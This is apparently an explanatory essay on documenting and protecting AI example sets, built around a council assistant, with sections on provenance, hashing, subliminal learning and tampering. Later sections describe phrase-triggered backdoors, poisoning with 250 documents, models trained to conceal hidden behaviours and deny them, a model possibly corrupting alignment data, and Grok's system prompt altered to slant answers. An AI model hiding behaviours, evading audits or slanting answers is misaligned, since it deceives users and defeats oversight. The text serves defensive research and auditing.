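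OpenAI handles age mainly with a rule. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in December 2025 the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which would cover the 17-year-old whatever her circumstances. A fixed age is easy to apply and hard to dispute, but it puts someone with a job and a flat in the same group as a 13-year-old. Cases could still settle what help users in that group should get.

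### Would a model learn the reason?

A person who reads the panel's decisions can look for the reason behind them, but a model may learn something else that the examples happen to share. Caputo recounts an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which a father takes off his hat on entering a church to teach his son how to behave. The boy can't tell from this alone which features of the act he should copy. He might conclude that the rule applies to all large buildings, or only to that particular hat. Sunstein notes more generally that any two cases are alike in endless ways, so an analogy needs some theory of which similarities count.

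Variants that differ in only one fact should help a model learn how that fact affects the answer. If the answer changes when only the age changes, little else can explain the difference. But in the variants that Feng and colleagues published, GPT-4 changed what the advertisers do with data and also rewrote much of the rest. For example, the owner of a "popular" game company in one version is the proprietor of a "prominent" one in another. If people judged these cases differently, a model could learn to associate the difference with the wording. Changing only the relevant words, by hand or with a template, would be duller but would reduce that risk.

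Some evidence suggests that models fail to learn how people weigh principles. Buyl and colleagues ranked the 21 principles by how strongly Anthropic's annotators favoured each, then did the same for models trained on the annotators' choices. A reward model built on Llama-3 learned most of the annotators' ranking, reversing only 14% of the pairs of principles. A Llama-3 language model trained with such reward models reversed 71%, about the same as the 69% before that training, so the annotators' priorities had not carried over to the model that would talk to people. These were small models, and the researchers asked them to choose between two answers, which may not match how they write their own.

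Adding the reason to the training text may help, as it did when Anthropic trained Claude on transcripts with ethical reasoning. But a model can learn to recite a reason without using it, so the curator should test the model on cases where the reason calls for a different response than the surface details suggest. For the health service, these might include a 35-year-old teacher who mentions her school and a 14-year-old who writes like a lawyer.

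### Old decisions and old values

Precedent makes decisions consistent by having later decisions follow earlier ones, including mistaken ones. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court allowed a state to sterilise people against their will. According to Caputo, Sunstein blames the judge's reliance on a very general principle of public welfare and thinks a proper comparison with other cases would have restrained him. Sunstein may be right about the reasoning, but the decision still became a precedent.

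Old values can persist less visibly in an example set. Chen and Zhang treat every past judgment as reliable, so an outdated case keeps influencing decisions until somebody removes it. Machine-made variants make the problem larger. If each of 33 seed cases had five dimensions and three variants along each, the repository would contain 495 variants, and a panel that overruled one seed case would also have to reconsider the 15 derived from it. Otherwise, the software could keep retrieving the old answer in slightly different words.

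One safeguard is to give a single decision less force. Caputo mentions a civil-law doctrine under which courts treat a line of decisions as authoritative only after many similar rulings. A curator could likewise mark a first decision as provisional, let it guide only very similar questions, and apply it more widely once other panels have reached the same result. The drawback is that the assistant would be less predictable in the meantime.

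### Appeals and published opinions

A losing party can appeal a court's decision, lawyers can criticise the published opinion, and a legislature can pass a law to reverse the result. Caputo considers the legislative check important because it gives the public some control over how judges extend old decisions to new facts. Buyl and colleagues add that court precedents develop gradually, case by case, whereas a choice about an AI model can affect millions of conversations as soon as the model is in use.

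OpenAI has some of these checks. Any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, people from several departments approve the final text, and the company publishes each new version. OpenAI also tests its models against the document. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the Spec as changing when OpenAI finds new cases that need a rule. This process resembles a legislature revising its laws more than a court hearing appeals. A user can send feedback about an answer, but OpenAI doesn't have to issue a reasoned decision on it.

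The council could work more like a court because it has far fewer contested examples. It could publish each one with its reason and any dissent, and let residents challenge it before people who didn't make the original decision. A Mill Lane shopkeeper could then argue that the Harbour Street precedent shouldn't apply because Mill Lane has no other parking nearby. If the reviewers rejected the argument, they would have to explain why the difference doesn't matter, and the curator could use their explanation the next time a street had no other parking nearby.

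## What record should each example carry?

Reviewers of an appeal like this one can't tell whether the Harbour Street precedent should cover Mill Lane unless they know who settled the first case, on what facts and under which instructions. These details are part of the example's provenance, and the council would need them for other jobs too.

One use of the record is to trace a bad answer to its source. Suppose the assistant tells a resident that the cycle lane is certain to go ahead. If the assistant uses an example store, staff can look up the examples it retrieved, find that an officer wrote one of them after misreading a committee paper, and check what else that officer wrote. If it was fine-tuned on the examples instead, staff can't look up which ones led to the answer. They can only look for likely causes, such as a batch from one author or one generating model, and retrain without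 those examples.

A record of where each example came from also shows whose values the set reflects. If a council describes its examples as the town's own, it should know how many came from residents, how many from its communications team and how many from a model.

Consent is another reason. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) includes among its guiding values people's right to control whether public resources include their language data. If a resident withdraws an answer, staff can delete it from a store the same day, but they also need a list of any models fine-tuned on it to know which ones to retrain.

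### One complete record

This invented record is for the council's sample answer about Harbour Street. It includes a fingerprint, which helps show that nobody has altered the example since the panel approved it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Example and version | HS-017, version 3 |
| Question | Should Harbour Street lose its parking to a cycle lane? |
| Good answer | Councillors have not voted yet. The lane would replace 38 parking spaces. Police recorded 11 collisions involving cyclists there in five years. Supporters put safety first. Some shopkeepers expect to lose trade, and some disabled residents need the spaces near the pharmacy. The consultation closes on 30 October. |
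| Bad answer, with reason | "Yes, safety has to come first." Takes a side before the vote. |
| Author | A language model wrote the first draft (exact version and prompt on file); contributor 014, a communications officer, rewrote it |
| Instructions in force | Writing guide 4: give the facts, then the main arguments; recommend nothing on a scheme before councillors vote |
| Dates | Written 2 September 2026; review due on the day of the vote |
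| Language and place | British English; this town only |
| Value claim | Before a vote, the assistant should help residents weigh a scheme, not steer them |
| Reviewers | A highways officer checked the figures; 17 residents chosen by lot approved the answer, 12 to 5, and the council had agreed to accept their decision |
| Dissent | Four: a direct question deserves a recommendation. One: disabled parking should come first. |
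| Consent and licence | Panel members agreed to publication of votes without names; anyone may reuse the text with credit; the model's terms allow this use |
| Where used | Website assistant's example store since 20 September; no fine-tuning |
| Change history | Version 1, model's draft; version 2, contributor 014 added the collision figures; version 3, panel added disabled parking |
| Fingerprint and signature | 7c1e…a94f; signed with the council's key |

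The instructions are among the most useful entries because, without them, a reader might attribute the missing recommendation to contributor 014's own caution rather than to the writing guide, which ruled one out. The value claim gives critics something specific to dispute. Mushkani's Prompt Commons has a similar field.

Nobody will fill in fifteen fields for each of several thousand machine-written examples. Most of the entries would be identical, so the council could record the model, instructions and licence once per batch and give each generated example the number of its seed. It could fill in all fifteen fields only for contested examples, of which there might be only fifty.

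### What a fingerprint can prove

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short string that software calculates from a text of any length. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 256 bits, usually printed as 64 letters and digits. The same text always gives the same hash. Changing "would replace" to "will replace" gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same hash.

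One further hash can cover the whole set:

$$h_{\text{set}} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, h_n)$$

Here *H* is the hash function, *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the hashes of the individual records, and ‖ means joining them end to end. Adding, deleting, reordering or editing any record changes the result. If the council prints the result in its minutes, a resident with a copy of the set can check months later that it is still the set the panel approved. The printed result has to be kept where the council's database staff can't edit it, because anyone who can change an example can also calculate a new hash.

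A digital signature adds evidence of who vouched for the record. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key and the hash to produce the signature, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the hash. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature that passes this check without the private key.

A valid signature proves only that the text has not changed since somebody with the key signed it. The answer could still be slanted, and contributor 014 may not have written it. Work that a contractor secretly copied from ChatGPT would pass the same check. The date is whatever the signer typed, unless an independent service adds its own signed timestamp.

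A signature also doesn't show that anyone trained a model on the signed set. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes using zero-knowledge proofs, which can convince an outsider that a training run used particular data without revealing the data. It also warns that these proofs mean little unless the claims about the data are credible, so someone still has to keep an honest record of where the examples came from.

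### Why reading the example is not enough

Even an honest reader with the complete text can miss what a model will learn from it. The strangest case is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
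2. Software discards every continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The researchers fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats, although a reviewer could read all 10,000 lists without finding a cat in them. Skills can also pass from teacher to student this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer a general collection of instructions. A student trained on those answers became 16.8 percentage points more accurate at counting letters, while a control student trained on answers from the model without the letter-counting training did not improve.

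The effect is strongest when the teacher and student start from the same model. *Beyond Owls* found no transfer to a student from another model family, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none in either direction between the OLMo and Qwen families. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did detect transfer between different models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, but it was much weaker. They counted a run as a success if the student's preference for the target animal was stronger than every control student's.

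| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in preference, successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

These were very small models, many with only 160 million weights, so the percentages may not hold for commercial ones.

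The system prompt matters too. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student model with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. When they tested it with the same prompt, 98% of its answers about favourite animals mentioned wolves, the teacher's favourite. The figure was 13% without a system prompt and under 1% with one that called the model Qwen. They conclude that the effect is fragile and depends on LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on instead of all the weights. The effect disappeared in their tests with full fine-tuning, but Tang and colleagues produced it that way in one of their small models, so a curator can't rely on full fine-tuning to prevent it.

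For the council, the riskiest arrangement is having a model generate examples and then fine-tuning the same model on them, which is also convenient. This is a practical reason to record the generating model's exact version, so a curator can see whether it is related to the model being fine-tuned.

Selection can also carry a hidden trait, even when people wrote every example honestly. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tests a method, devised by Aden-Ali and colleagues, that gives each preference comparison a score:

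$$w = \left[\log p(y^{+}\mid x,s) - \log p(y^{-}\mid x,s)\right] - \left[\log p(y^{+}\mid x) - \log p(y^{-}\mid x)\right]$$

Here *x* is the request, *y*⁺ the preferred answer, *y*⁻ the rejected one, *s* an instruction to show some trait, such as flattery, and *p* the probability a model gives each answer. The score is high when the instruction shifts the model towards the answer that annotators had already preferred. The researchers used these scores to choose 25,000 of 740,000 existing comparisons, and models trained on that selection showed more of the trait than models trained on a random selection. Unlike ordinary subliminal learning, this also works when the student is a different model from the one used for scoring.

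An auditor who reads the 25,000 comparisons could find each one reasonable, because the slant comes from leaving out the other 715,000. Each set therefore needs its own record of the selection rule and the rejected examples. Software from the same research offers some help with detection. It searches for a prompt that would reproduce the data's effect, and it recovered prompts that reflected the hidden traits.

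Other problems need no hidden signal. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on examples in which choosing by sex is normal, such as livestock breeding. The share of unacceptable answers to questions about equality between people rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%. General alignment tests barely detected the change. Adding general safety examples did not reliably prevent a similar problem with privacy, but adding good examples from the affected field did. Recording where an example is meant to apply won't stop a model from applying it elsewhere, but it helps testers choose related subjects to check.

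An example's effect can depend on what the model already believes. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training on harmless but false answers can make a model broadly misaligned, and that the effect grows with how strongly the model disbelieves them. With false answers in mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60%. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed that data that passes safety screening can still misalign a model.

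### How complete are records now?

The largest audits come from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers who trace training sets to their origins. The first, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), examined 1,858 fine-tuning datasets. The three main hosting sites gave no licence for 69% to 72% of them. By searching papers and code repositories, the auditors cut the share without a licence to 30%. The sites also listed 16% to 29% of the datasets under overly permissive terms, often because somebody had mistaken the code's licence for the data's licence.

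*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), the Initiative's second audit, covered nearly 4,000 datasets. For more than 55% of the content, the dataset's licence was inconsistent with the restrictions on its sources. Among machine-written sets, the most common entry for the generating model was "ChatGPT, version unspecified", which is too vague to check whether the author model and the student model share a base model.

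Neither audit set out to record who wrote the examples or what instructions they followed. The first identifies each dataset's creators only by institution. A set could therefore do well in both audits and still lack the information most relevant to a contested example.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, the share of downloads going to models that disclosed available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect a change in what people download, since most downloads before late 2022 were of small models that classify or compare text. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 7.1% of 1.9 million models on the site named their training datasets. But more than nine in ten of the 1.9 million had no "likes", so this figure is weak evidence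 about the models people use.

Records of individual judgments are rare even in medicine. *VIDS* (2026) found that three of the four public medical image sets it checked had no provenance for individual annotations. A record can also be complete but wrong. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found two datasets whose papers made provenance claims that their own methods sections contradicted.

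### Do the standard formats record authors and instructions?

Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which are written answers to a standard list of questions about why and how a dataset was made. Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a machine-readable format with an optional extension for responsible AI. The table also includes two formats that Mahari and colleagues discuss.

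| Format | Authors of the examples | Their instructions | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | Asks who collected the data and how they were paid | No separate question, though the answer on procedures may include them | A whole dataset, in prose |
| Data statements | Asks for the demographics of speakers and annotators | No separate question | A whole dataset, in prose |
| Data Provenance Cards | Institutions only | No | Many datasets at once, in searchable form |
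| Croissant with its extension | Optional fields for annotators | Optional field for the annotation procedure | A dataset and its columns, in machine-readable form |

Croissant suits the council best. All four formats describe datasets rather than single examples, but a curator can add columns for author, instructions and dissent to the data and describe those columns in Croissant. Croissant can also record each file's hash.

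But optional fields tend to stay empty. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated machine-readable inventories for models on Hugging Face. Every required field had an entry, but fields such as limitations and responsible use were often weak or missing. Software such as *CroissantMiner* (2026) can extract Croissant metadata automatically, but it can't recover instructions that were never recorded. The council should therefore make the author and instructions fields compulsory for contested examples.

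### What the law requires

The main European and Californian rules treat fine-tuning as training, so they cover fine-tuning sets. They largely don't cover in-context examples, even though people can use these to steer a model just as deliberately.

| Rule | Who has to document | Fine-tuning sets | In-context examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, public summary of training content | Developers of general-purpose models | Yes | No, unless the model trains on them |
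| EU code of practice, documentation form | Developers that sign the voluntary code | Yes | Not as training data |
| EU AI Act, data rules for high-risk systems | Providers of those systems | Yes | Not mentioned |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Yes | Not mentioned |

The duty to publish a summary of training data took effect in August 2025, although models already on the market have until August 2027. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reviewed five published summaries for *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026). Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. Blankvoort and colleagues suggest the delay may be because the European Commission had no power to enforce the duty until August 2026. Cost is a poor excuse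 for not publishing, since small teams managed to comply.

Even a good summary would reveal little about a contested example, because it describes broad categories and the main sources. A thousand sample answers about politics could fall under one of these without being mentioned. On the code's form, developers also describe how they obtained and annotated their data, but they give those answers to regulators on request, not to the public.

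The Act's high-risk rules cover the origin, annotation and possible biases of data. Most of them were originally due to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them. They would matter for a system that decides who receives benefits, but probably not for one that answers questions about a cycle lane.

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including sources, licensing, personal information and any synthetic data. Its definition of a developer includes local government agencies that substantially modify a system for public use, so a Californian city that fine-tuned an assistant might have to publish a summary. The EU's guidelines set a much higher threshold. A deployer normally takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use about a third of the computing power that went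 into the original model, and fine-tuning on fifty examples about streets would never use that much.

None of these rules requires a public record of the instructions, value claim or dissent behind an individual example. A council that wants residents to be able to challenge its answers will have to record more than the law requires.

### Who should see the record?

Publishing each example's full record would harm some of the people who helped curate the set. If the panel had only one wheelchair user, neighbours could guess who wanted to prioritise disabled parking, even if the record left out names. Hashing the names wouldn't help much, because anyone could hash every name on the electoral register and look for matches. Random codes are safer if the list linking them to names is kept elsewhere.

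Annotators' welfare can also justify leaving something out of the record. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* discusses projects that did not measure agreement between annotators for some languages, to spare them further exposure to abusive text. The paper accepts this reason but recommends stating it along with the omission, so that readers don't mistake a deliberate choice for carelessness.

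Developers also worry that a rival could copy an expensive set, or that an attacker could study examples of refused requests to find wording that the model won't refuse. These are fair reasons to withhold some examples, but much weaker reasons to withhold the instructions, what kinds of people wrote the answers, or how often those people disagreed. Trade secrecy is an especially weak reason for a council, because it has no competitors in answering questions about Harbour Street.

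Staged access can settle much of this conflict:

| Who has access | What they see |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Contested examples, instructions, value claims, vote totals, summaries of dissent, change history and the set's hash |
| Auditors and approved researchers, under a confidentiality agreement | Security-sensitive examples, individual votes by code, rejected examples and generation prompts |
| One independent record-keeper | The list matching codes to names, for payment, consent and withdrawal |

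The published hash lets auditors confirm that their confidential copy is the one the council committed to. The software should add a long random number to each confidential record before hashing it, so outsiders can't discover a short entry by guessing. If a contributor withdraws, the council can delete the text and keep a dated note of the removal that doesn't name the contributor.

Jernite and colleagues propose a stewardship organisation in which rights holders and other stakeholders share decisions about language data. A single council could hardly afford one, but several could share a record-keeper. Residents could then withdraw a dissent without having to ask the officer they had criticised.

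## Who may change the set, and how would tampering be noticed?

An independent record-keeper can protect the residents who contributed to an example set, but someone still has to be able to edit the examples. The council should give that power to as few people as possible and make sure none of them can use it alone. It also needs a way to notice insider tampering. The usual safeguards work fairly well against a rogue employee, but much less well when the people in charge order a change and hide it.

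### Who can reach the examples?

In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) observe that most data for fine-tuning and preference training is private, so an attacker usually needs inside access to alter it. They also suspect that developers vet this data less strictly than text from the public web, where developers expect attacks.

They consider national governments the most likely attackers of leading AI systems and insiders moderately likely, though an intelligence service may also recruit an employee. A town council probably has less to fear from foreign spies than from an officer with strong views on a local policy, such as cycling, but much the same kinds of people can get access to its examples.

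| Who | How they could reach the council's set | What would limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Communications officers | They edit examples as part of their job | A second person has to approve each change |
| Supplier's staff and contractors | They run the database or write batches of examples | They can't approve a release, and the council checks each batch |
| Council leader or chief executive | They can order an officer to make a change | People outside the council can see the change |
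| Intruder | A stolen password opens an officer's account | One account isn't enough to release a change |
| Model that drafts examples | Staff may accept its drafts unread | It has no permission to release its own work |

Banerjee and Aarne want particular scrutiny of executives, who can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews.

Tampering by models is a newer concern. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) warns that a rogue person or model could corrupt the alignment data they help to produce. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models available when they wrote probably couldn't do this deliberately, but might soon be able to. The council doesn't have to settle whether models can, because a slanted draft needs the same check whether or not the slant is deliberate.

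### What has happened so far

The best-documented incidents involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users noticed a new line in its system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. xAI reversed the change after users complained, and Babuschkin said the system was working as it should. Keeping the prompt open did let users catch the change, but only after it had gone live.

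On 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt again, and Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI admitting that the change "circumvented" its code review process. In the full statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI promised to publish its system prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It didn't say who had made the change or how they had avoided review, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the new checks would have stopped it.

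Another case involved training code. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 and later sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. ByteDance alleged that the intern tampered with a model-training project in June and July because of a grievance over how the company allocated resources (TechNode, 2024). Fortune (2024) described social media posts that put the damage at up to $10 million, but ByteDance said the interference had not affected its official projects.

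Data suppliers have also exposed their clients' files. Scale AI kept project documents for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Business Insider reviewed 85 of these documents, which included instructions and training data. Some files were editable, which is arguably worse than a leak. If the editable files included instructions to annotators, one altered sentence could have influenced thousands of judgments by honest workers.

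In March 2026, attackers hid malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting applications to AI services. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). Meta paused its work with Mercor, and the breach may have revealed how developers select data and have it labelled (The Next Web, *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk*, 2026). Mercor had not confirmed the full extent of the exposure when TechRepublic published *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*.

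These incidents involved prompts, training code and suppliers' files, and none is a confirmed case of someone altering an example set. Banerjee and Aarne also describe a security researcher who placed text in public code repositories. The Chinese developer DeepSeek then trained its R1 model on that text, which let users bypass the model's safeguards, but it was pretraining data from the open web. The closest report to tampering with an example set is from the anonymous contractor who told Cox about picking the worst answers on purpose, and nobody has shown what effect that had.

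The lack of confirmed cases is only weak reassurance. Grok answers many questions in public, and in February users could read its prompt, but few outsiders see a company's fine-tuning examples. A slanted example could therefore go unnoticed for much longer than a change to Grok's prompt, or be mistaken for careless work.

### How few altered examples can matter?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents into the pretraining data to create a backdoor, a hidden response that made a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase but behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked for every size of model, though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

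This finding concerns pretraining, and gibberish is a cruder result than a slant towards cycle lanes. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive a developer's later safety training. But in their smaller fine-tuning experiments, too, the number of altered examples mattered far more than their share of the set, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also cite an earlier study in which 100 altered examples were enough to make a model treat chosen words or phrases as negative, which is closer to the slant a council would worry about.

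A curator therefore can't count on many good examples to dilute a few bad ones. In an example store, a single altered answer about Harbour Street might be enough, because the software would probably retrieve it whenever a resident asked about the street.

### Rules for approving changes

Many people may need to read the examples, but few need to edit them. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers tell regulators how many people have each level of access and how they log and monitor that access. These details would go in a confidential annex, because a malicious insider could learn from them. The council could publish its approval rules and the number of editors without publishing how it monitors them.

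Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person authorise any change to a dataset. The council might adopt rules like these:

| Change | Who may propose it | Who has to approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a fact or a date | Any officer | A second officer, after checking the source |
| Add, reword or remove a contested example | Any officer or resident | Someone outside the editing team, or the residents' panel if it settled the original |
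| Withdraw a harmful answer urgently | The officer on duty, who may act at once | A second person, within 24 hours |
| Change the writing guide, the test questions or anyone's access | A manager | Someone who doesn't edit examples or report to that manager |

The approver has to be able to refuse a change. Two communications officers who share a manager may find it hard to reject each other's work, and even harder to reject their manager's.

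Software should enforce these rules, because someone at xAI bypassed a review process that was already in place. The council's assistant could be set to load only releases digitally signed by both the proposer and the approver. An officer could still write an unapproved example, but the assistant wouldn't use it.

The council also needs a log that staff can add to but can't rewrite. Banerjee and Aarne suggest write-once storage, regular hash checks, and a record of every edit or filter. A copy of the log, like the set's hash, should be kept where the database staff can't access it. When examples come from a supplier, the council should ask who handled each batch, though Banerjee and Aarne think methods for suppliers to prove their data's integrity need more research.

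These precautions take time, and Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that the friction discourages companies from adopting them. If correcting a spelling mistake takes two signatures and a meeting, officers will start sharing passwords. The council should use quick checks for routine changes and save the demanding ones for contested examples.

### Reading a sample or reading the changes

Suppose an insider has altered 10 of the 2,000 examples in the council's set. An auditor who reads 100 at random will probably miss all ten. If the set contains *N* examples, of which *K* are altered, and the auditor reads *n*, the chance of drawing at least one altered example is

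$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-K}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

| Examples read, out of 2,000 | Chance of drawing at least one of the ten |
|---|---|
| 50 | 22% |
| 100 | 40% |
| 200 | 65% |
| 520 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

To have a 95% chance of detecting tampering, the auditor has to read more than a quarter of the set. Even then, the auditor can't detect deletions from a random sample, because it can't include deleted examples.

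Comparing the set with the last signed release is much more efficient, because software can list every addition, deletion and edit since then. If there have been 60 changes and ten are bad, a reviewer who reads all 60 will see all ten, including any deletions. This works only if the last release was sound, so somebody has to read the first release in full.

The reviewer also has to recognise a bad change. Suppose reviewers spot each slanted edit half the time, independently of the others. A random check of 100 examples then finds at least one of the ten only about 22% of the time, while reading every change finds at least one 99.9% of the time. But even reading every change catches all ten only 0.1% of the time, so after finding one, the council should recheck everything the same person has changed. In practice, the misses would probably not be independent, because a reviewer who doesn't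 notice that one answer plays down the shopkeepers' losses may well miss the same slant in the other nine.

The council could test its reviewers by planting slanted edits among the real ones and counting how many they catch. Banerjee and Aarne recommend a similar test for automatic data filters. The software would have to remove every planted edit before release.

Some alterations leave no sign that a reader could recognise, as the experiments on subliminal learning showed. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which a language model couldn't filter out the altered data even when it had exact information about how the attack worked and what behaviour it produced.

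### Testing the assistant and undoing a change

The before-and-after tests that the council needs for honest changes can also reveal tampering. The council could ask the same 200 questions each time and have someone examine any answer that shifts, including answers on subjects the change wasn't meant to affect. On 15 May 2025, the day after the South Africa change, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that this may have been a side effect of an instruction to be sceptical of mainstream accounts.

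A model's answers can vary between runs, so the council should ask each question several times. If a change makes the assistant recommend the cycle lane in one answer out of ten, the council will miss it 90% of the time by asking once, and about 12% of the time by asking 20 times. The people who edit examples shouldn't see all the questions, or they could tune the set to pass them.

Fixed questions are poor at finding backdoors. The models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned behaved normally unless the chosen phrase appeared, and a tester who doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to type it. Asking the model outright is easy and sometimes works, but a denial proves little because a model can be trained to give one. When researchers built test models with hidden behaviours for *AuditBench* (2026), the models often revealed those behaviours under direct questioning, so the researchers trained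 them not to.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reveal a model's hidden behaviours without knowing what triggers them. The tester fine-tunes the model on examples of the suspected behaviour but adjusts only 3% to 25% of the weights that such training would normally adjust. This revealed hidden behaviours that standard tests missed. But the tester has to suspect the right behaviour and be able to train the model, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared the technique with others in a realistic audit.

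Access to the training data can make a model's hidden objective easier to find. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to identify it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the exercise doesn't show how much the data alone helped.

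Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its publisher describes as a rough research note, recommends tracking all training data in a tamper-proof way and using it in audits. According to the note, leading developers probably audit only the finished model now. That may be enough today to catch a model that secretly serves somebody's interests, but it may not be once models get better at hiding things. Developers may also need to start building the tracking system well before they need it. The council's much simpler version is to keep an exact copy of every release and a record of which model used it.

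Those copies also let staff undo a change. They can restore the last good release of a prompt or example store in minutes, but they have to retrain a fine-tuned model unless they kept an earlier version to switch back to. They should save the altered set as evidence before replacing it.

Restoring the examples doesn't correct the answers residents have already received. If the software records which release was in use each day, the council can at least publish the dates when the assistant gave slanted answers about Harbour Street.

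### When the people in charge order the change

These safeguards mostly assume that the approver wants to stop a bad change. Suppose that, three weeks before an election, the council leader tells officers to make the assistant favour the cycle lane. One officer rewrites the examples, another approves them, and both sign the release. Everyone has followed the procedure, but the change is still insider tampering if the council conceals it, because residents will go on treating the assistant as a neutral guide.

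The political retuning of Grok in 2025 was a partly public version of this. In June, Grok told a user that violence by right-wing Americans tended to be deadlier. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that the newspaper traced what followed by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts xAI had used on different dates. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

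Under the prompt from 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. On 6 July, xAI told it to be "politically incorrect", and it then answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. After Grok praised Hitler that month, xAI apologised and withdrew the prompt, but on 15 July the company restored an earlier one that again allowed such answers. WBUR (2025) reported another case, in which Musk disliked Grok's answer that misinformation was the greatest threat to Western civilisation and said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns.

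Musk's control was far from complete. FlowingData (2025) quotes the newspaper's finding that by 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved right, but about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues.

Much of this happened in the open. Musk complained publicly, and xAI had been publishing its prompts since May. By 8 July, Fortune (2025) was reporting users' complaints about the new instructions. But many chatbot users will never look up the prompt, and those who do may not see the problem. According to Newsday, one line that xAI published in May was "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media," which plenty of people would consider good advice.

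A published prompt may also be incomplete evidence. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some other hidden control. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when somebody asked for openness about those controls too.

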